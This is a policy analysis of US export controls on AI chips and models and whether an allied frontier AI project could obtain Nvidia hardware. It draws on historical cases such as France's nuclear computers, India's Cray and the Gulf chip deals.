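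The control might help the project recruit researchers. For French and Canadian researchers who could no longer do their jobs at American laboratories, a well-funded laboratory in Paris or Montreal would be an obvious choice. The US government would find it hard to stop American engineers from joining them, since ECRA gives it little power over what Americans do at a civilian laboratory abroad.

The project would feel the loss of American models much sooner than the loss of chips. If Commerce ended access to the models, the project would lose them within hours and keep only the answers it had saved. It would keep the chips it already had if BIS stopped shipments, and would feel the shortage over months or years. But model access can also return overnight, as it did on 1 July, whereas a project whose chip order is refused may lose its place in the queue and have a half-empty data centre for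 a year.

Model weights are harder to take back than chips or access to a hosted model. A delivered chip eventually breaks or becomes obsolete, and nobody can duplicate it. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make more copies and run them for as long as they have suitable hardware. The US government can cut off a model that an American company runs for its customers, but not one that people have already downloaded. It also could not cut off a model that the coalition had trained for itself. It would have to prevent the training, which would require control over the chips.

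### The position in December 2026

In November, BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and apparently also removed the only entry for model weights on its control list. BIS (2026) presented the November rule as a measure about chips and servers, and its announcement does not mention restrictions on using models. A French company can use Fable 5 today without anyone needing an American licence.

Commerce can still send a letter like the one of 12 June, because neither Congress nor BIS has changed the provisions that Lutnick cited. Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly method, in which BIS could publish a control in 0Y521, a temporary category for items it has not yet classified, and say which technical features of a model cause concern. Developers would then know in advance which models might need licences.

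The administration's official policy is voluntary review. On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order also provides for a clearinghouse where agencies and companies can share information on software vulnerabilities. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that the White House had disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

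HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) asks how voluntary the review can be after what happened to Anthropic. A developer that declines now knows Commerce can shut down a model on a Friday evening. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government before launch and, at the government's request, first released it to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

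This informal process could damage a foreign frontier project as much as a licence requirement could. Officials could ask an American developer to leave the project off its list of partners. The project would have no licence decision to challenge and might never learn why it was left out.

No public sign of another licence requirement on foreign use of a frontier model has appeared since June. BIS does not publish its letters, so a developer could have received one privately. A letter as broad as the first would be hard to hide, because customers would notice that the model had stopped working.

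## How Washington has treated foreign computing projects

The June letter cut off allied users of Claude more or less by accident, so it is weak evidence of how Washington would treat an ally's own AI project. Washington's past decisions about foreign computing projects are better evidence. Since the 1960s, several administrations have had to decide whether another country's strategic programme could buy the best American computers. They withheld those computers from French weapons designers for about eleven years, sold India a smaller machine than it wanted, and licensed chip exports to the Gulf in return for security promises and investment.

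### France's nuclear weapons programme

France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960 and then worked towards a hydrogen bomb, which takes a great deal of calculation to design. Both the civil side and the weapons division of the French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) needed fast computers. The CEA was interested in the 6000 series, which the American company Control Data announced in 1964 and whose top model, the 6600, was the fastest computer in the world.

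According to Mounier-Kuhn's *Les supercalculateurs* (2013), President Kennedy had already made all American assistance to France conditional on its integration into NATO and its compliance with the McMahon Act, the American law on nuclear secrets. In April 1964, the Johnson administration's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) told agencies to withhold any help, including sales of equipment, that was likely to advance French nuclear forces by "significantly affecting timing, quality or costs" or that would mark the United States as a major supplier. The memorandum did not mention computers, and it left the details to technical guidance that the agencies would write later.

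By the end of the year, two computer sales to France were waiting for a decision. Rusk discussed them in *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President’s Special Assistant*, along with a French request for 63 kilograms of uranium-235. He wanted to approve the uranium because the United States had promised to supply it in a 1959 agreement and refusing would barely inconvenience the French. No agreement covered the computers, and he thought the main issue was whether refusing them would slow the French programme enough to justify interfering with trade. He wanted more time to work that out.

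Washington refused the licence in May 1965, according to Mounier-Kuhn, though some histories say 1966. In October 1966 the French finance minister, Michel Debré, and the US Treasury Secretary, Henry Fowler, reached a compromise that allowed the CEA's civil side, but not its weapons division, to buy American computers. The civil side received a Control Data 6600 a year later and a large IBM machine in 1968.

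France tested a hydrogen bomb in August 1968 despite the embargo. It is unclear how much the embargo delayed the test, because French leaders had not fully backed the research until 1966, and a tip from a foreign source then helped the scientists. The compromise must also have been hard to enforce, because both divisions belonged to the same organisation and a computer bought for reactor research can also run weapons calculations. BIS has a similar problem with data centres that serve many customers.

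### Did the refusal produce a French substitute?

In 1966 France also launched Plan Calcul, a state programme to build up a national computer industry. One reason was the refused licence, and another was the American company General Electric's 1964 takeover of Bull, France's leading computer maker. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a history based on the programme's archives, places it within de Gaulle's wider policy of national independence. The government had hoped to create an ordinary industry, but ended up as the programme's funder, entrepreneur and customer.

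The programme did not produce a replacement for the 6600. The new state-backed company, CII, concentrated on mid-range business computers, and Mounier-Kuhn describes the plans for its large machine, the P4, as very vague. French organisations kept buying abroad. By 1969 France had 148 large computers of all makes, more than any country except the United States. Control Data had 32 machines there, seven of them from the 6000 series. In 1975 the French government decided to merge CII with Honeywell-Bull, which had a large American shareholder.

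The refusal did encourage a domestic industry, but that industry mostly served other markets because few customers needed a supercomputer. An AI coalition might find more customers, since many buyers besides the project itself would want a good training chip, but its chip would still have to compete with Nvidia's.

### How the embargo ended

By the 1970s the policy behind the embargo had largely changed, and President Nixon's administration had begun secretly helping the French nuclear programme. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* suggests that the administration kept this help secret partly because other allies might ask for the same treatment.

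The computer restrictions stayed in place. In 1974 Henry Kissinger, then Secretary of State, told the French that he would look sympathetically on a request for a Control Data 7600, the successor to the 6600, for weapons design. The Pentagon did not object either, so the French ordered one. But when Control Data applied for the licence in July 1975, officials at the State Department, the Commerce Department and the government's energy research agency balked. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt write in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* that the officials' only guidance was the 1964 memorandum and the letters between Fowler and Debré. Fowler had also cited the Limited Test Ban Treaty as a barrier, but Lodal and Sonnenfeldt saw little basis for that reading.

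IBM complicated matters by objecting when it learned that a competitor had an order. The government had discouraged IBM from pursuing the same customer in 1974, so any exception would have to be open to IBM as well. If an administration allowed Nvidia to supply a restricted project today, AMD would presumably object within days.

In May 1976, *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* recommended making an exception. Kissinger argued that a refusal might slow France's nuclear programme somewhat but would not stop it, and that it would offend the French and push them to combine several weaker American computers they already owned. He also hoped that approval would encourage France to help tighten the rules on nuclear exports. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had doubted that it would, because one computer gave Washington little to bargain with.

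According to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1976), President Ford met the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, on 17 May. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Ford telling Giscard that there is still "an internal problem with IBM" over the computer, "but I have made the decision". This was a political approval, and the licence still had to go through the Commerce Department.

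France was a founding member of NATO when Washington first refused the licence, so an alliance does not rule out a refusal. But Washington objected to nuclear weapons outside NATO's control, a narrower and more obvious danger than a general-purpose AI model. Kissinger gave way because he thought a refusal would achieve little when the French programme was already well advanced. A refusal would hurt a new AI project much more, at least until it had most of its chips.

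### India's Cray

India was friendly with the United States but not an ally. It bought many of its weapons from the Soviet Union and had tested a nuclear device in 1974. In the mid-1980s it wanted American supercomputers to forecast the monsoon. The best machines came from Cray Research, whose founder had designed the 6600 at Control Data.

American officials worried that a US computer could help India design nuclear weapons, or that the technology might reach the Soviet Union. After a year of deadlock, the two countries reached a tentative agreement on safeguards in December 1986, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. The computer would cost $15 million, and India wanted at least two.

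The United States then limited which model India could have. In November 1987 a minister told the upper house of India's parliament that Washington would release the Cray X-MP/14 but did not consider the X-MP/24 "releasable" (Rajya Sabha, 1987). The models used the same processor, but the X-MP/24 had two of them instead of one. The minister said the smaller machine met India's needs. The governments also agreed to consult regularly so that the limits would keep up with advances in technology and in India's abilities.

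The conditions continued after delivery. According to India Environment Portal's *Fray over Cray*, the computer stood in the national weather forecasting centre in New Delhi under direct American security until 1994. Indian newspapers complained of "American highhandedness" when Indian aeronautical engineers could not use it. *delayed delivery obsoleted sn1205 before delivery* (2021) reports that Cray officials cited those articles as evidence that the safeguards worked. Guarding one computer is practical, but it would be hard to guard millions of chips that belong to a foreign government, which is partly why BIS now relies on reports and customer checks.

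### The PARAM machines

The Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in 1988 to build its own supercomputer. Computerworld's *india agency offers build to order supercomputer* attributes the decision to the American restrictions. Three years later, C-DAC produced the PARAM 8000, which could perform a billion operations a second by dividing the work among many ordinary processors instead of relying on a few very fast ones.

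Washington was still restricting computer sales in 1991, when it set a ceiling of 900 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations a second, a forerunner of TPP). As a result, Cray had to abandon a sale to the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. According to Business Standard, the US government withdrew the restriction in 1993, after computers of that power had become commercially available. That availability is enough to explain the change, although India also had the PARAM by then, and the timing has encouraged the idea that India's success forced the United States to give way.

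C-DAC sold 30 PARAM machines in the years after 1991, four of them abroad. On paper, the latest PARAM in the mid-1990s was ten times as powerful as one of Cray's well-known models, but buyers had to adapt their own programs to use it, according to Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray*. A former C-DAC engineer who had moved to Cray's parent company likened the difference to that between a product and a prototype. C-DAC's head, Vijay Bhatkar, called the preference for Western machines colonial. Both had computers to sell, but the weather centre was a customer, and it reportedly still planned to buy a more advanced Cray after moving some of its forecasting programs to Indian computers.

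A later American restriction threatened the Indian weather service's plan to replace its old Cray with a new one for about 500 million rupees. Business Standard expected C-DAC to gain sales as a result. India's experience supports part of the usual warning about export controls, that refusing a sale can create a foreign competitor and further restrictions can then protect it. But C-DAC had still not won over the customer whose order started the dispute.

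The United States restricted complete supercomputers, but India could still buy the PARAM 8000's British processors on the open market. An AI coalition would lack that advantage because BIS now controls AI chips themselves. A country that followed C-DAC's method would have to use chips below the limits, and it would need tens of millions of them to match Leicht's project.

### Microsoft and G42

The United Arab Emirates is the clearest modern case of a government that wanted a large AI industry and needed American permission to get the chips. Since 2023, Nvidia has needed licences to send its best chips there. The main Emirati company is G42, whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the country's national security adviser. American officials worried about G42's links to China, which included investments there and equipment bought from Huawei.

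In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment and sell its Chinese investments. The companies also signed an agreement, negotiated with the US and Emirati governments, committing them to security standards and customer checks. Smith said Microsoft could seek damages through arbitration in London if G42 broke its promises. He also said later stages might involve sending chips and model weights to the Emirates, which would need the Commerce Department's approval.

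Microsoft later published figures for the licences it had received. Under President Biden it could bring in the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, and in September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of 60,400 more, in the form of much newer chips. If Microsoft measured equivalence in TPP, the total is

81,900 × 4,992 ≈ 409 million TPP

or about 11,400 B200s. Microsoft owns these chips and uses them to serve its customers with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The licences were a test of whether Washington trusted the location and the American operator, and they gave the UAE computing power on its own soil without giving an Emirati developer control of it.

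### The Abu Dhabi campus and Humain

During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Press reports described a preliminary agreement to allow the UAE up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. About a fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. G42 would build the first gigawatt of the campus, called Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle would run it.

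The campus is about as large as Leicht's project, but it does not prove that the US will supply a foreign project on that scale, because most of the computing power would belong to American companies. At 100,000 chips a year, G42 would receive 400,000 over four years, about 13 per cent of what Leicht thinks a frontier project needs.

Saudi Arabia announced its own company, Humain, on the same trip. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns it, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it. Humain planned to buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years, beginning with 18,000. It develops an Arabic language model, ALLaM, but much of its business is building data centres for others. In November 2025 it agreed to build a 500-megawatt site for Elon Musk's xAI.

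The Commerce Department released chips much more slowly than the announcements suggested.

| Date | Recipient | Quantity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | UAE, mostly American operators | Up to 500,000 chips a year | Preliminary agreement |
| September 2025 | Microsoft in the UAE | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s | Licensed |
| November 2025 | G42 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | Authorised |
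| November 2025 | Humain | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | Authorised |

The GB300 is a Blackwell product, so G42 and Humain each got permission for just over 1 per cent of the number of chips in Leicht's plan, after waiting six months. American companies received licences for the UAE first, and the Commerce Department reportedly held those back until the UAE had made firm plans to invest in the United States.

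The investment terms were unusual for an export control. The UAE promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE, and officials described the first licences as matching Emirati investment dollar for dollar. The authorisations for G42 and Humain also depended on security and reporting requirements that BIS would supervise. A government that makes a similar bargain has to invest in American data centres as well as buy the chips from Nvidia. A coalition struggling to raise $500 billion for its own project would find those terms very hard to accept.

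The November 2026 rule gave the Emirati arrangement a more permanent legal form. Sellers still need a licence to ship advanced chips to the UAE unless BIS has approved the recipient in advance, but BIS reviews applications for other recipients with a presumption of approval. These terms are more generous than those for most countries where a licence is required. They also give BIS considerable control, because access depends on which companies it has approved.

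Washington has tolerated some foreign model development. Emirati institutions have trained several language models, including the Falcon series and K2 Think, and Washington still granted the authorisation for G42. These models are well behind the frontier, though. The Gulf approvals went to partners that had agreed to limit their ties with China, host American companies and invest in the United States. None had publicly said it wanted to replace Claude or ChatGPT.

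### The American AI Exports Program

The Trump administration has also tried to make independent projects less attractive. In July 2025 the President ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program, which would promote "full-stack" packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security measures and applications abroad. Groups of companies would propose packages for particular countries and explain who would build, own and operate the data centres. Successful proposals could get loans, guarantees and diplomatic help from the US government.

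The order does not forbid a country from buying only chips, and companies in the programme must still follow the export rules. But a coalition that wanted Nvidia's chips to train its own model would be a poor candidate for American financing, because it would be asking for the package's chips while trying to replace its models. The coalition could still cite the programme to argue that an administration trying to sell chips abroad should welcome a very large customer.

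### Allied projects

European countries have so far bought their chips without much interference. The largest public machine, JUPITER in Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia processors, each with roughly the TPP of an H100. Together they equal about 10,600 B200s. JUPITER is a scientific supercomputer that AI developers share with climate researchers and physicists.

In February 2025, the European Commission proposed raising €20 billion for its AI gigafactories. By that summer, 76 groups had expressed interest and together planned to buy at least 3 million advanced processors. This matches Leicht's number, but the groups were competing, and the original plan had room for no more than about 500,000 chips. The gigafactories would also serve many companies and researchers, so no single laboratory could count on all the computing power.

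The Commission's frontier AI initiative, announced in October 2025, is closer in purpose to Leicht's proposal. It aims to bring together European developers and give them access to public supercomputers. An associated competition called for an open model with at least 400 billion weights. Under the formula in the AI Diffusion Rule, training a model of that size that uses every weight for each token would take about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. The initiative could therefore produce a useful model with far less computing than the leading laboratories use.

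Mistral is the most plausible starting point for a European frontier developer. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million to equip a 44-megawatt data centre with 13,800 Nvidia GB300s. The site is in Bruyères-le-Châtel, the village south of Paris where the French nuclear weapons division has its main research centre. Mistral was aiming for 200 megawatts across Europe by the end of 2027, about 4 per cent of the power that Leicht's project would need. Mistral, Nvidia, the French state investment bank and the Emirati fund MGX are also planning a campus at Fouju that could eventually reach 1.4 gigawatts. Nvidia owns shares in Mistral, so it would have a further reason to object if Washington stopped the chip sales.

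South Korea has gone further than any European country in ordering chips. Its government was already running a competition to develop a national foundation model when Nvidia said in October 2025 that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the government, Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. A few days after Nvidia's announcement, President Trump said that the United States would not let anyone else have Nvidia's most advanced chips, and this caused some alarm in Seoul. No rule followed, and in November the Commerce Department authorised exports of Blackwell chips to G42 and Humain.

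The more recent national plans are smaller. Neither Japan's Noetra nor Canada's "sovereign AI foundation" is a sign that its government will pay for millions of chips.

No public record shows the United States refusing chips to any of these allied projects. This is limited evidence of tolerance, because sellers do not need licences for most of the countries involved, so BIS has had no applications from those countries to refuse. The South Korean order is the largest, but it is less than a tenth of Leicht's 3 million chips and is split among five buyers with different uses for them. No ally has yet tested whether Washington would let it buy enough chips to compete directly with the leading American laboratories.

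## How US policy has reversed itself across administrations

An ally that ordered 3 million chips would need the US government to keep allowing the sale for about four years. Since 2018 the government has imposed several technology restrictions and then lifted them within weeks or months, but it has kept others for years, including the ban on selling China the best AI chips.

### The main decisions since 2018

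ZTE and Huawei, which appear in the first rows of the table, are Chinese makers of phones and telecoms equipment.

| Date | President | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Trump | BIS bans American sales to ZTE for seven years | Tightened for ZTE |
| July 2018 | Trump | BIS lifts the ban after ZTE pays a penalty | Loosened for ZTE |
| May 2019 | Trump | BIS puts Huawei on the Entity List but temporarily licenses some sales | Tightened for Huawei |
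| 2019 | Trump | The Dutch government, under American pressure, keeps ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China | Tightened for Chinese chipmakers |
| May and August 2020 | Trump | BIS extends US controls to foreign-made chips for Huawei | Tightened for Huawei and its foreign suppliers |
| October 2022 | Biden | BIS restricts AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Tightened for China |
| October 2023 | Biden | BIS tightens the chip limits and covers more countries | Tightened for China, the Gulf states and others |
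| December 2024 | Biden | BIS restricts high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment | Tightened for China |
| January 2025 | Biden | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule and new checks for foundries | Tightened for most countries, with exemptions for 18 allies and partners |
| April 2025 | Trump | The government requires a licence for Nvidia's H20 | Tightened for China |
| May 2025 | Trump | BIS stops enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule | Loosened for most countries |
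| July and August 2025 | Trump | The government promises H20 licences, then asks for 15% of the revenue | Loosened for China |
| September 2025 | Trump | BIS issues the Affiliates Rule, which extends Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones | Tightened for those companies |
| November 2025 | Trump | BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year | Loosened for the same companies |
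| December 2025 and January 2026 | Trump | Trump allows H200 sales for a 25% cut, and BIS begins case-by-case review | Loosened for China |
| June 2026 | Trump | The Commerce Department requires a licence for foreign use of two Anthropic models, then withdraws the requirement | Tightened for all foreign users for 18 days |
| November 2026 | Trump | BIS restricts chips that Chinese companies use remotely and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule | Tightened for China and five other countries |

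### What survived a change of president

Changes of president have mattered less than the table might suggest. Trump's first administration pressed the Dutch to keep ASML's best machines out of China, and Biden's officials later persuaded them to restrict some older models. Biden also kept Huawei on the Entity List. Since October 2022, neither president has let Nvidia sell China its best chips.

Both administrations also restricted chips that Nvidia had designed to fit under the limits. The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was fast and could exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia made versions of the A100 and H100 for China with slower connections. A year later BIS dropped the test for connection speed, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains, and Nvidia could no longer sell those versions to China without a licence. Nvidia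 then designed the H20, which Trump's officials restricted in 2025. A coalition that planned to buy chips just below the limits could not count on the limits staying the same.

The sharpest break between administrations was over how to treat friendly countries. Biden's officials wanted worldwide licensing, with quotas for countries such as Poland and India, but Trump's officials dropped the plan before it took effect. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called this "a great reversal of a wrong policy" in an interview transcribed by Tom's Hardware (*Export control was a failure*, 2025).

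For a buyer in France, however, the break made little practical difference. BIS did not enforce a licence requirement for sending AI chips to an ordinary French company in France at any point between October 2022 and December 2026. The uncertainty mostly affected China, the Gulf and South-East Asia. That is encouraging for an allied project, but nobody in France was ordering millions of chips in those years, so it doesn't show how BIS would treat an order of that size. A four-year project that started in 2027 would also outlast Trump's term, which ends on 20 January 2029.

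### Restrictions that lasted only weeks

The fastest reversals happened within a single administration, and all of them under Trump.

| Restriction | How long it lasted | What the US government received |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on sales to ZTE, 2018 | 13 weeks | $1 billion, another $400 million held in escrow, and new management at ZTE |
| H20 licence requirement, 2025 | 14 weeks until the government promised licences | Later, a promised 15% of the revenue |
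| Chip-design software letters, 2025 | About 5 weeks | Progress in trade talks with China |
| Affiliates Rule, 2025 | 6 weeks | A pause in new Chinese controls on rare earths |
| Anthropic's models, 2026 | Under 3 weeks | Security commitments from Anthropic |

BIS banned sales to ZTE because the company had lied about punishing employees who broke American sanctions. ZTE depended on American chips, and within a month it said its main operations had stopped. Trump then wrote that too many jobs in China were at risk and told the Commerce Department to help ZTE. The Senate voted to restore the ban, but Congress removed that provision from the final defence bill, which also gave BIS its present powers under ECRA.

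The US government reversed its position on Nvidia's H20 chip more than once. On 9 April 2025 press reports said the White House had dropped its plan to restrict the chip after Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club. That same day the government told Nvidia it needed a licence. Nvidia got no grace period to sell its stock or fill pending orders, according to Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025). In July officials promised to grant the licences, and in August Trump said Nvidia would give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October.

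For the H200, Trump raised the government's share to 25 per cent. ECRA does not allow BIS to charge fees for licence applications, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The administration got around these limits by routing the chips from Taiwan through the United States and charging an import tariff.

The Affiliates Rule had a security purpose, because without it a listed company could keep buying through a subsidiary. BIS nevertheless suspended it for a year as part of a trade truce between Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. BIS then extended the suspension by only two months, to January 2027. The short extension looks like a way to keep the rule available for the next round of talks.

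A refusal of chips to an ally might last much longer than the three months or so seen in the second table, which contains only restrictions that ended quickly. Huawei has been on the Entity List for more than seven years, although Trump said in June 2019 that American companies could go on selling to it. The US refused computers to French weapons designers for about eleven years. ZTE could fix what officials had complained about by paying a penalty, and Anthropic could do so by blocking a jailbreak. Huawei had no such remedy, because officials objected to having a Chinese company of that kind in the world's telephone networks. A foreign frontier project would have no remedy either if officials objected to its existence.

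### Chips for China, no models for allies

By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 AI chips for Chinese buyers. A month later, it told Anthropic that even people in allied countries such as Canada could not use the AI model Fable 5 without a licence.

The contrast is real but less extreme than it looks. The approvals covered chips such as the H200, from the generation before Blackwell. When Trump announced the H200 decision, he excluded Blackwell and its successor, Rubin. Fable 5 was Anthropic's newest model. Both decisions fit a policy of selling the previous generation of technology and withholding the newest. By that standard, Blackwell, which Leicht's project wants, is becoming the previous generation, because Nvidia has begun selling Rubin.

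That standard does not explain how BIS treats different countries. Since November 2026, BIS has reviewed applications for Singapore, a close security partner, case by case, while it reviews applications for Saudi Arabia under a more lenient presumption of approval. Closer ties to the United States therefore do not reliably bring better treatment.

### Three theories of what chip controls are for

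Officials who want to **deny rivals computing power** set out their case in 2022. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the month before the first chip rule that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". The concern was partly military, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2024) lists modelling nuclear explosions as one use of advanced chips. The best evidence for the policy is that Chinese companies go to great trouble to get round it, smuggling chips and renting them abroad. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

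A policy of denial can still allow exports to allies. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a restrictive strategy that would control chips, large clusters and model weights, and perhaps also the work of Americans who help develop AI abroad. Even under this strategy, the trusted countries would probably include Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, and perhaps other advanced democracies. India, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates would be left out. A French project would have a good chance of being trusted too, as long as it kept its models away from China.

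That condition would rule out one way of making the project look harmless. In an 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Tom Reed, suggested that the coalition could offer to make the world's best open-weight model, so that the best one would no longer be Chinese. Leicht thought Washington would dislike this too. If the coalition published a model four months behind the frontier, American defenders would have four months before every hostile state and terrorist group had the same abilities, and American developers would have four months to earn money from each new model before a free one undercut it.

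The second theory is that the United States should **keep the world dependent on American chips**. Huang is its best-known advocate. In May 2025 he said the controls had failed, because Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95 per cent to 50 per cent while Chinese companies gained "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to catch up, as Shine's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* reports. Developers who write software for Nvidia chips find it expensive to switch to other chips, so each sale makes the next one more likely. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made a similar argument to defend selling the H20, which he called Nvidia's fourth-best chip.

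Nvidia profits if people believe this theory, which is a reason for caution but doesn't refute it. A bigger problem is that a country can refuse to become dependent. When the US allowed H20 sales to China again, the Chinese government told its companies to be wary of the chip. Because China was funding a domestic chip industry long before 2022, it is also hard to say how much of Huawei's progress the controls caused.

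Allies are more willing buyers, so the theory ought to favour selling to them. A French laboratory with 3 million Nvidia chips would depend on an American company about as much as any customer can. But some supporters of exports want to sell partners only enough computing power for uses below the frontier and keep the largest clusters in American hands. They want the world to depend on American models as well as chips, so they would be much happier to sell France chips for running Claude than for developing a replacement.

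Finally, some officials treat controls as something to **trade for concessions**. This theory fits Trump's decisions best, from the ZTE penalty to the investment the Emiratis promised in return for chips. The best argument for it is that controls lose value over time. China will eventually make better chips, so the United States might as well get something for access while access is worth having. In 2025 the United States got rare earths, which American factories needed badly.

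Once other governments see what the United States would trade a control for, they stop believing that the control is about security. That matters because the United States needs the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to run their own controls. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a reprinted comment from Chatham House, adds that controls on hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI.

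Under this theory, an allied project could probably get a refusal reversed by making concessions, but it could not know in advance how large they would be or even what they would concern. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that American negotiators had brought food safety standards into talks on a technology deal with Britain. A coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia has many more disputes with Washington that an official could link to a chip licence.

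### Who decides

Formally, the Commerce Secretary decides, because ECRA gives him most of the powers and BIS writes the rules. The dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, suggests that he can also block a decision by not acting.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained about this on television in November 2026. He said the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on an export control list for months, but "Commerce has the pen" (Associated Press, *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). State, Defense and the Treasury would be a majority of the committee that votes on the Entity List if all five departments took part. But Commerce chairs the committee and publishes the results, and it isn't clear that the committee ever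 voted on Megaspeed.

BIS had stopped listing anyone. In December 2024 it added 140 names in one package, according to Mondaq. Reuters' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that BIS published no additions between October 2025 and 11 November 2026, the longest gap in more than a decade. Reuters had found in June that the administration was holding off on listing DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that it had identified as security risks.

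*Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) gives a more detailed account, based on six unnamed sources. It reports that Trump approved action against suspected diverters in May, in August and again on 5 November, and that Lutnick and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler resisted each time. On the last occasion, Lutnick warned that a crackdown would start a trade war with China. After Trump had decided, Lutnick offered to develop options. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick. According to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, Trump acknowledged the tension between the two departments and suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

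The November rule appeared less than two weeks after the 5 November meeting. BIS announced it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. So officials outside BIS can write a chip restriction and have BIS issue it, if the President backs them.

Fewer people are involved than the list of departments suggests, because Marco Rubio is currently both Secretary of State and national security adviser. The Commerce Secretary must consult the holder of one of those posts before adding a country to the licence list.

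Nvidia has had more influence than most of these departments. Caputo and Curi report that Huang largely convinced Trump and Lutnick that selling weaker chips to China is good for American security. His company regained permission to sell the H20 within 14 weeks and won approval for the H200 five months later. It could not prevent the original H20 letter or the November rule. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) calls that rule the first policy response to a scandal about Huang.

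Reuters reported that US intelligence officials believed a Chinese businesswoman with a close relationship to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang was spying for Beijing. The woman, Alice Huang, used to lead Megaspeed. China denies the allegation, and Trump said Jensen Huang had told him he had no idea. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, according to ITPro's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (2026), and the Associated Press also reported his departure. A person familiar with the BIS investigation of Megaspeed told the Associated Press that Nvidia had not intervened in it. Even so, officials who side with Nvidia on a foreign sale now have more to explain.

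Congress has usually wanted tighter controls than the President but has often failed to get them. It gave up its ban on ZTE in 2018 and its priority for American chip buyers in 2025. According to ABC News, senators are now considering bills that would let Congress review licences for sales to China, require the Commerce Department to track chips, and press allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. None of these proposals would protect an allied buyer from a refusal.

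### From controlling models to controlling chips

Leicht infers that a government willing to restrict frontier models would surely restrict chips for a project trying to reproduce them abroad. He told 80,000 Hours that officials had just called Fable too dangerous for the open market because someone might get round its safeguards. He asked why they would then sell chips to Europeans who planned to build their own Fable and use it however they liked.

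This reasoning is hard to fault. If a model is dangerous in foreign hands even when an American company can monitor it and switch it off, it is more dangerous when no American can do either. Officials may also worry about allied users in particular. Reed cited a Wired report that the June order was partly a response to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that the administration alleged had ties to China.

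But the inference depends on officials applying the same principle from one decision to the next, and in 2026 they did not. Lutnick signed the letter that cut off foreign users of Fable 5. During the same months, according to Caputo and Curi, he was resisting restrictions on companies suspected of sending Nvidia's chips to China.

The November rule supports the same conclusion. Holland & Knight notes that it removed both the control on model weights and the accompanying foreign direct product rule. That product rule was the only US regulation that applied to a foreign project's own model, and BIS deleted it five months after the June letter. BIS had disowned the whole AI Diffusion Rule long before, so it was probably cleaning up its regulations rather than expressing a considered view about allied AI. Still, officials seriously worried about a French Fable had a reason to keep the product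 rule.

Leicht says in *The Moonshot* that the June order had domestic motives, and that officials used export controls because nothing else was as powerful at short notice. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* similarly treats the order as part of Washington's effort to reassert control over American AI companies, with Anthropic as the public example. If Anthropic was the real target, the order is weak evidence of how the same officials would treat a customer of Nvidia.

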